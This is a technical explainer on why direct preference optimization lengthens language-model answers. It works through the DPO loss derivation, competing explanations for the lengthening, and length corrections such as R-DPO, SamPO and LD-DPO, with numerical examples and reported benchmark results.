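# Length penalties and length-debiased log-ratios in direct preference optimization

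## How DPO scores an answer and how added length is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly on it. DPO needs no separate reward model. DPO also tends to make models write longer answers than they did before, and longer than the answers in their training data. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several changes to the DPO loss to stop this. All of them work on the score that DPO gives an answer and the difference between two such scores.

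### From preference pairs to a loss

Training starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary next-word training on good example answers. For a prompt $x$, this model writes two answers, and a labeller picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "lose") make a preference pair. Many projects instead reuse public collections of pairs written by another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their model on the chosen answers so that it starts closer to the data. Training uses a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the point of comparison throughout.

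The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the labeller's choices to numbers. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

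Given such a reward, RLHF looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers is from the reference model's. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model could shift toward answers on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

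This problem has an exact solution. Writing the KL divergence as an expected log-ratio and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the task of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

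and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model in training, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$. It takes the reference model's answers and multiplies the probability of each by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to the common factor $Z$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of just 0.1 makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before.

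As it stands the formula is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

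$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The number $m$ is the margin. Each of its two terms is an implicit reward $\hat r$, the score DPO gives an answer without training a separate reward model.

### The score is a sum over tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities and its logarithm is a sum. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the implicit reward out in this form:

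$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is a token log-ratio, which is positive when the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does and negative when it gives a lower one. The formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens, so a 200-token answer contributes 200 terms and a 50-token answer contributes 50. Length therefore affects the score, although researchers disagree about how much of DPO's verbosity this explains.

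The gradient of the loss shows what the margin does during training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, the gradient weight, sets how hard the pair pushes. (The derivation in the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* has the sign inside $\sigma$ reversed; the version in its main text, given here, is the correct one.)

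At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero, the margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Suppose that later, with $\beta = 0.1$, the token log-ratios sum to 6 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one. The margin is then 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, the loss is 0.31 and the weight is 0.27. If the two sums were swapped, the margin would be −1 and the weight 0.73. A pair's weight therefore falls as the model ranks it correctly by a larger margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate. The same weight applies to every token of both answers, so anything that shifts the margin, including length, changes how strongly the whole pair affects the update.

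### Two senses of "KL"

The literature on length in DPO uses "KL divergence" for two different things. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give the standard definition for two language models $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over all possible answers, with each answer weighted by its probability under $p$. No one can compute it exactly for a modern language model, so practitioners sample answers from $p$ and average their log-ratios. The true value is never negative, though the log-ratio of a single answer can be. The penalty in the RLHF objective is a KL divergence.

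Lu and colleagues use the term "KL divergence" differently. They call $\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ the chosen KL divergence and the matching quantity for $y_l$ the rejected KL divergence. Each is computed on a single fixed text from the dataset, not averaged over texts sampled from the model being trained.

A model with only two possible answers, A and B, shows the difference. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time, and the trained model gives A 80% of the time. The log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for B. The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. If the answer in the dataset is B, its "KL divergence" in the second sense is −0.92, although a KL divergence can't be negative.

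Negative values are common in real training runs too. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected answers fall while the margin between them grows. A fall is to be expected from the definition above, because the log-ratio, averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one. This average falls below zero once the two models differ (in the example it is −0.22).

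Lu and colleagues use "debiased" or "down-sampled" KL divergence to mean a changed sum of log-ratios inside the loss. This change puts no new limit on how far the model may move from the reference. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports an actual KL divergence, estimated per token on answers the trained model wrote.

### How much longer the answers get

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, made the first study of the length problem in DPO. They used two datasets of human preferences. Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") consists of conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR of short summaries of Reddit posts. In both, the chosen answers are slightly longer:

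| Length in tokens | Chosen: mean | Chosen: median | Rejected: mean | Rejected: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 | 57 | 75.7 | 51 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 | 36 | 35.2 | 34 |

The difference in means is about 5% on HH (3.9 tokens, against a standard deviation of roughly 74) and 8% on TL;DR. Park and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO at three values of $\beta$ and sampled 256 answers to held-out prompts. The trained model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the training data, and many were longer than almost any answer there. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. Most of the growth came early. On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, answers reached almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

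A small $\beta$ also lets the model move further from the reference, but Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence. With a length penalty in the loss, models trained at $\beta = 0.05$ wrote answers about as short as those of plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, yet their KL divergence was significantly higher.

DPO also does not always double the length of answers. When Lu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 with DPO, its answers grew 42%, from 262 to 372 tokens. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length barely changed, from 421 to 422 tokens, probably because Meta had already trained that model with both RLHF and DPO. In the 2026 tests by Ferrara and colleagues, DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by a third (288.6 to 384.5 tokens) and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by 22% (309.7 to 378.2).

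### Measuring what a correction removes

Because the starting lengths differ so much, a correction's token count means little on its own. Ferrara and colleagues therefore report the share of the lengthening that a method takes away:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{DPO length} - \text{method length}}{\text{DPO length} - \text{reference length}}$$

The share of DPO's added length that a method removes is 0% for plain DPO and 100% for the reference model. In the Tulu 2 experiment, DPO added 372 − 262 = 110 tokens to the reference model's answers. SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, gave answers of 339 tokens, so it removed 372 − 339 = 33 of those tokens, or 30%. The share is negative for a method whose answers are longer than DPO's, and it exceeds 100% for one whose answers are shorter than the reference model's. It is useless where DPO adds almost no length, as on Llama-3-8B-Instruct,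 where SamPO's 375 tokens would give it a share of 4,700%.

The share carries no information about whether the answers are any good. For that, most studies ask a strong language model to compare answers, and such judges have a liking for long ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built the usual remedy. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The raw win rate is the average probability with which the judge prefers the tested model. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these verdicts:

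$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta L/\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and the hyperbolic tangent makes each additional increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

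The adjustment removes much, but not all, of the judge's bias. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's length-controlled rate still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, though some of that spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a fuller answer can be a better one. Across models, the length-controlled rate also agrees more closely with rankings by human users than the raw rate does (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

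Cutting weak answers short can inflate a length-controlled win rate, which matters for anyone testing a method that shortens answers. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strong ones whole, its raw win rate was 3.7% but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A safeguard in the final version of the regression lowers the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

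Neither measure can establish that the text a method removed was padding. The 33 tokens that SamPO cut per answer might have been repeated caveats or a step in an explanation, and the count would be the same. Ferrara and colleagues note of their own results that length has no natural target, because the longer answer is sometimes better, so the token count shows how much a model's answer length changed but not whether the new length is right.

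Separating padding from content requires knowing how long a sufficient answer would be. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear for each of 304 prompts, and they count only the characters beyond that length. They had to use only prompts with an obvious short answer, such as the capital of a country or a one-line command, because few open-ended requests have an agreed minimum.

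Answers can also end up too short. Lu and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. On HH, its answers averaged under 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links", the SimPO model wrote "Sure!" With GPT-4 as judge, SimPO's answers still beat the SFT model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's.

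## Three explanations of why DPO lengthens answers

Park and colleagues attribute the doubling of answer length in their tests to the labels, in which people slightly favour longer answers, and to training, which carries that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. Lu and colleagues agree but add a cause in the loss itself, where the longer answer of a pair contributes more token log-ratios to the margin. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the low probability of long texts biases the direction of training.

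Each explanation came with its own change to the loss. R-DPO adds a penalty per token, SamPO uses equal-sized token samples from the two answers, and LD-DPO reduces the weight on the tail of the longer answer. A change can shorten answers even when the explanation behind it is wrong, so the explanation has to be tested separately.

### A small bias in the labels, extrapolated

Park and colleagues argue that the labels slightly favour length, that training fits an implicit reward to those labels, and that this reward depends on length much more outside the training data than inside it. Because the trained model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, they reason that any excess length in its answers must come from that reward.

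The last step is correct but explains little. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which holds for every model, however well or badly it was trained, so a shift toward longer answers will always appear as a higher implicit reward for them. This leaves open why data with so small a length gap should produce such a reward.

The main evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who compared the implicit reward on two sets of answers, using models trained at $\beta = 0.1$ with and without a length penalty. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's chosen and rejected answers, and a negative correlation under a strong penalty. On answers that each model had written itself, a linear regression on length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the reward.

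Some of this contrast is arithmetic. When the trained model writes an answer, it draws each token from its own distribution, and the expected log-ratio of that token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big) \ge 0$$

Each token therefore adds a positive amount on average. If that amount is 0.02, the total is 2 for a 100-token answer and 6 for a 300-token answer. The implicit reward then rises with length even in a model that has learned nothing about length. Dataset answers came from other sources, so their log-ratios can be positive or negative and don't necessarily accumulate with length. The correlation also appeared in the models trained with a length penalty, as expected from this arithmetic. The 30 to 46%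 is therefore weaker evidence of a learned length preference than it looks.

A follow-up has a result that the arithmetic doesn't explain so easily. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They sampled each model's answers to held-out prompts and fitted

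$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

Length explained much more of the variance in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when a smaller KL budget kept the model closer to the reference. Under simple accumulation, length should instead explain more at larger budgets, because for small departures from the reference, the average token log-ratio grows in proportion to the KL divergence, while its scatter grows only with the square root of the divergence.

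Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model whose capacity is limited by its size or a tight budget relies more on simple features of the data, such as length. But the explained variance measures how closely the reward follows length, not how long the answers become. In tests by Park and colleagues, the longest answers came from small values of $\beta$, where the budget is large.

Extrapolation is possible because the loss contains only the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt, three possible answers and two contradictory labels, where $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ in one and $y_2$ to $y_1$ in the other. The loss is lowest when the margin between these two answers is zero. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a model that gives each of them 50% reaches this minimum, but so does a model that gives each of them 1% and the remaining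 98% to $y_3$, which is not in the dataset.

They found the same behaviour in a small recurrent network trained on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO lowered the probability of both paths and moved a substantial share of the total probability onto paths absent from the data.

Neither demonstration gives long answers an advantage over short ones. On this account, the labels must determine whether answers get longer or shorter. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two DPO models trained with the same method on different labels. GPT-4o labelled the preferences for one model, and a rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer labelled them for the other. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the first model's answers were about 200 characters longer on average. The paper explains that GPT-4o, like other AI judges, probably favours long answers.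 The comparison shows that labels affect length even when the loss is unchanged, but the difference is not a pure measure of length bias, because changing the labeller also changes which answers win on quality.

The timing of the growth also fits. In the HH run where answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the data, plain DPO's win rate also peaked at that point. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns to write more, which the GPT-4 judge rewards, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

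### Unequal token counts

Lu and colleagues note that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, its extra terms produce what they call an overestimated reward. If the chosen answer is shorter, its reward is underestimated, even when it is the better answer. They argue that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, so the model learns from long, plausible answers and neglects short, sound ones.

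A pair with answers of 200 and 120 tokens shows what this argument requires. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that the chosen answer's mean log-ratio is always 0.02 per token above the rejected answer's. If both answers had 160 tokens, the margin would be 0.1 × 160 × 0.02 = 0.32. With unequal lengths, it depends on the sign of the log-ratios:

| Mean log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Margin and gradient weight, chosen answer longer | Margin and gradient weight, chosen answer shorter |
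|---|---|---|
| +0.03, +0.01 | 0.48, weight 0.38 | 0.16, weight 0.46 |
| +0.01, −0.01 | 0.32, weight 0.42 | 0.32, weight 0.42 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | 0.16, weight 0.46 | 0.48, weight 0.38 |

In the top row, the longer chosen answer gives a margin of 0.1 × (200 × 0.03 − 120 × 0.01) = 0.48, and the shorter one gives 0.1 × (120 × 0.03 − 200 × 0.01) = 0.16. This is the overestimation that Lu and colleagues describe. In the bottom row the order reverses, because every additional token of the chosen answer now subtracts from its score. In general, if $a$ and $b$ are the mean log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, making the chosen answer the longer one changes the margin by

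$$\beta\,(200-120)(a+b) = 8\,(a+b)$$

So a longer chosen answer gets too high a reward only if $a+b$ is positive.

In practice it is often negative, because DPO after supervised fine-tuning tends to lower both answers' implicit rewards from their starting value of zero, as *From r to Q* found. This fall doesn't mean that training has failed, since in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first rose as the chosen answers' log-ratios fell, and dropped only later. If the model wasn't first fine-tuned on the chosen answers, the log-ratios don't necessarily fall, so researchers have to measure the sign.

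The other problem is the gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. A pair with an overestimated reward therefore has less influence per token than one with an underestimated reward. The introduction of Lu and colleagues' paper mistakenly reverses this relationship, although the appendix derives the correct weight.

When the log-ratios are negative, however, the two mistakes cancel. Pairs with a longer chosen answer then have the smaller margin and so the larger weight, 0.46 against 0.38 in the example. These pairs do influence the model more, as Lu and colleagues say, but because their rewards are too low. If the log-ratios were positive, pairs with a shorter chosen answer would get the larger weight.

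This weighting develops during training, since at the first step every pair has weight 0.5, whatever the lengths. But the longer answer contributes more terms to the gradient from the start, because the gradient of an answer's log-probability has one term per token. At the first step, each term is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the update pushes the log-probabilities of 200 tokens up and 120 down, and the reverse if it is the rejected one.

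*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, draws the usual conclusion from this gradient, that training encourages verbosity if chosen answers are systematically longer. That conclusion also depends on how answers end. A model stops by producing an end marker, so at every ordinary token it could have stopped but didn't. Making that token more likely makes stopping there less likely, but only to the extent that stopping was likely to begin with. The effect is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and may be large at the end of a paragraph, so most of the 80 extra tokens probably have very little effect on the length of future answers.

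When all weights are equal, the direction of this push depends on the labels. Chosen answers in HH average 3.9 more tokens than rejected ones, so the push favors longer answers, but a dataset with shorter chosen answers would push the other way. When the weights differ, even balanced data can push the model toward longer answers. For two pairs from the bottom row of the table, one with the longer answer chosen and one with the shorter, the pushes don't cancel, and about 80 × (0.46 − 0.38) ≈ 6 weighted tokens remain in favor of longer answers. The loss does depend on length, but much less than the raw difference in token counts suggests.

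### The long and short subsets

Lu and colleagues tested their account on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 preference pairs. They selected two subsets of 27,000 pairs by length alone. In one the chosen answer is always the longer, and in the other it is always the shorter. They trained Tulu 2 on each and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, covering school mathematics, instruction following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness:

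| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |

The model scored 49.69 before any preference training, and DPO on the short subset lowered its score by about nine points. More than two thirds of the drop came from IFEval, the instruction-following test, where the score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to underestimated rewards.

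The DPO scores alone can't separate the explanation based on token counts from the one based on labels, because the subsets differ in both. In the short subset the shorter answer always wins, so a model that learned only from the labels would also learn to be brief. It would then fail IFEval instructions such as writing more than 400 words. The comparison with SamPO is more informative because it keeps the pairs and labels the same. Counting the same number of tokens from each answer raises the short-subset score from 40.59 to 49.73, so the number of tokens in the loss affects what the model learns.

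In the short subset, the rejected answer always has more tokens than the chosen one, so plain DPO lowers more token probabilities than it raises on every pair. This imbalance may be what matters there, because it could damage the model's writing in general. SamPO corrects the imbalance, but it only brings the model back to about where it started.

When trained on the long subset, where the supposed overestimation occurs, SamPO scores no better than DPO (50.75 against 50.99). Lu and colleagues say that overestimated rewards hurt performance there, since DPO scored 51.97 when trained on the full dataset. But the full dataset is more than twice as large, which could also explain the difference. These are all benchmark scores, so we can't tell from them whether the model trained on the long subset wrote longer answers or whether SamPO shortened them.

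Answer lengths from other runs give a more direct test. If unequal token counts caused most of the lengthening, equalizing them should remove most of it. SamPO, which equalizes them, removed 30% in the Tulu 2 experiment on the full data. In September 2026, Ferrara and colleagues tested SamPO on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, and found more lengthening than with DPO, by 38% for their 0.5-billion-parameter model and 7% for their 8-billion-parameter one. Unequal token counts can't be the main cause in those runs, unless SamPO introduces some other pressure toward length.

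### Low likelihoods and large derivatives

Liu, Bai and colleagues look at how the loss responds to the probabilities of the two answers. Write $X_w = \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $X_l = \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The reference probabilities are constants, so the margin is $m = \beta\log X_w - \beta\log X_l + \text{constant}$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, which gives

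$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{X_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{X_l}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial X_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial X_l}\right| = \frac{X_l}{X_w}$$

The less probable answer has the larger derivative, and long answers are far less probable than short ones because their probability is a product of more token probabilities, each below one. If every token in the running example has a probability of one half, the 200-token answer has probability $2^{-200}$ and the 120-token answer has probability $2^{-120}$. If the longer answer is the chosen one, its derivative is $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times as large as that of the rejected answer.

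Liu and colleagues derive an asymmetry from this ratio. They argue that when the chosen answer is longer, training concentrates on making it more likely, so the model learns to write long answers. When the rejected answer is longer, training concentrates on making that answer less likely, which does not necessarily make the short chosen answer more likely. The model would therefore learn much less about writing short answers than about writing long ones.

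The gap in the argument is that training doesn't adjust $X_w$ and $X_l$ directly. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, and both probabilities change as a result. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_w}\nabla_\theta X_w + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_l}\nabla_\theta X_l, \qquad \nabla_\theta X = X\,\nabla_\theta \log X$$

Each probability in a denominator meets the same probability as a factor, and the two cancel:

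$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log X_w - \nabla_\theta\log X_l\big)$$

This is the DPO gradient again, with the same weight on both answers. In the example, the derivative that is $10^{24}$ times as large is multiplied by a factor that is $10^{24}$ times as small, so the difference cancels. At the first step, both log-likelihood gradients have a coefficient of exactly 0.05, whichever answer is longer. We therefore cannot infer a bias toward length from the ratio alone.

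The two pushes can differ in strength even with equal weights, because the longer answer's log-likelihood gradient has more terms (200 against 120), and these can reinforce or oppose one another. The extra terms come from the difference in token counts and have nothing to do with a factor of $10^{24}$.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* still makes this mistake, in a proposition that the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the rejected answer's log-probability than with respect to the chosen one's whenever the chosen answer is more probable. This is true of the derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves, but those with respect to the log-probabilities both have size $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

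Liu and colleagues also measured the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, $\log X_w - \log X_l$, when they trained Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The difference tended to be negative when the chosen answer was longer and positive when the rejected answer was longer. When they counted only the shared length, the average difference for the Llama 2 model rose by 19.66 on pairs with a longer chosen answer and fell by 14.01 on pairs with a longer rejected one. The Llama 3 figures were similar, at 18.37 and 13.68.

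These numbers confirm that length dominates the raw likelihoods, but they are weak evidence about the margin, because DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities when computing it. If 80 excess tokens each have a probability of one half under both the policy and the reference model, they lower the raw log-probability by about 55 and leave the margin unchanged. Liu and colleagues treat the raw difference as a reflection of the implicit reward, but at the first step of every run the margin is zero, however large the raw difference is.

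Their most useful evidence is an ablation with Llama3-8B-Instruct, in which they reduced the weight of the excess tokens in the chosen answers only, in the rejected answers only, or in both. They then measured the length of the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2:

| Answers with reduced weight on excess tokens | Mean length in tokens | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 393 | – |
| Chosen only | 352 | −41 |
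| Rejected only | 351 | −42 |
| Both | 308 | −85 |

Before DPO, the model's answers averaged 326 tokens. Reducing the weight of the excess tokens in both the chosen and rejected answers brings the average below that, so these tokens clearly contribute to the lengthening. Liu and colleagues say the primary cause is the rising likelihood of long chosen answers, but correcting the rejected answers removes just as many tokens as correcting the chosen ones.

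Counting tokens in the gradient also fails to explain this result. Plain DPO pushes down the excess tokens of a long rejected answer, which should discourage length, so weakening that push should lengthen the model's answers, but they became 42 tokens shorter. The gradient weight may explain why. When log-ratios are negative, the tail of a long rejected answer enlarges the margin and so reduces the influence of a pair in which the shorter answer won. Reducing the tail's weight could give such pairs more influence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the correction may redirect training toward the shorter chosen answer. Checking the gradient-weight explanation would require the log-ratios and gradient weights from these runs, separated by which answer was longer, and these can't be calculated from the raw log-probabilities that they plotted.

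## Charging a cost per token: R-DPO and its descendants

Park and colleagues attribute the lengthening to an implicit reward that strongly favours long answers outside the training data, although the labels favour them only slightly. Their remedy, regularized DPO (R-DPO), penalizes length by adding a number calculated from the lengths of the two answers to each pair's margin. It leaves every token log-ratio unchanged.

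### Deriving the loss

R-DPO starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a cost $\alpha$ for every token the model writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is still the reward behind the labellers' choices, and $\alpha$ is the penalty coefficient. The solution of the original problem holds for any reward, so $r - \alpha|y|$ can take the place of $r$:

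$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ now includes the length cost but still depends only on the prompt. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) - \alpha|y| = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Solving for $r$ moves the cost to the right-hand side, where it becomes $+\alpha|y|$. The labellers choose according to $r$, so the right-hand side with this added term goes into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z(x)$ cancels as before, which leaves

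$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin. If $\alpha$ is zero, or the two answers have the same length, this is the DPO loss.

In this derivation, the developer adds a length penalty to a reward that is otherwise correct, and $\alpha$ expresses how much the developer dislikes length. The same loss also follows from assuming that labellers judge quality but give each answer a bonus of $\alpha$ per token, and that the model should maximize quality alone. Under that assumption, $\alpha$ measures how much the labellers favour length and could be estimated from their choices, although Park and colleagues set it by hand.

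### Why the length term has a plus sign

The plus sign looks wrong, because it seems to credit the chosen answer for being long. But the lengths of the answers in a dataset are fixed, so the model cannot increase the term by writing more. The term has no gradient of its own and acts only through the gradient weight, which becomes

$$\sigma\big(-m - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Training fits the whole expression inside the sigmoid to the labellers' choices. Suppose those choices correspond to a reward lead of 1 for the chosen answer, which is 80 tokens longer than the rejected one. Plain DPO fits them with a margin of 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the length term contributes 0.8, so the margin only needs to be 0.2. If the chosen answer is instead 80 tokens shorter, with the same reward lead, the length term is −0.8 and the margin needs to be 1.8. Ferrara and colleagues, whose method adds a term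 in the same position, write that a comparison "teaches less" when bias explains part of its outcome.

The pair with answers of 200 and 120 tokens shows the effect on the weights. As before, $\beta = 0.1$, and the penalty coefficient is 0.01:

| Mean log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Chosen answer | Margin | Length term | DPO weight | R-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, +0.01 | longer | 0.48 | +0.80 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
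| +0.03, +0.01 | shorter | 0.16 | −0.80 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | longer | 0.16 | +0.80 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | shorter | 0.48 | −0.80 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

When log-ratios are negative, plain DPO gives more weight to the pair whose longer answer won, which left a balance of about 6 weighted tokens in favour of longer answers. R-DPO gives more weight to the pair whose shorter answer won, so the balance becomes 80 × (0.28 − 0.58), or about 24 weighted tokens against longer answers. The penalty also takes effect from the first step, when all margins are zero. DPO then weights every pair at 0.5, while R-DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.31 if the longer answer won and 0.69 if the shorter one did.

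R-DPO therefore penalizes length whether the lengthening comes from the labels, from unequal token counts or from something else. This makes it useful, but shorter answers under R-DPO are not evidence that the labels caused the lengthening.

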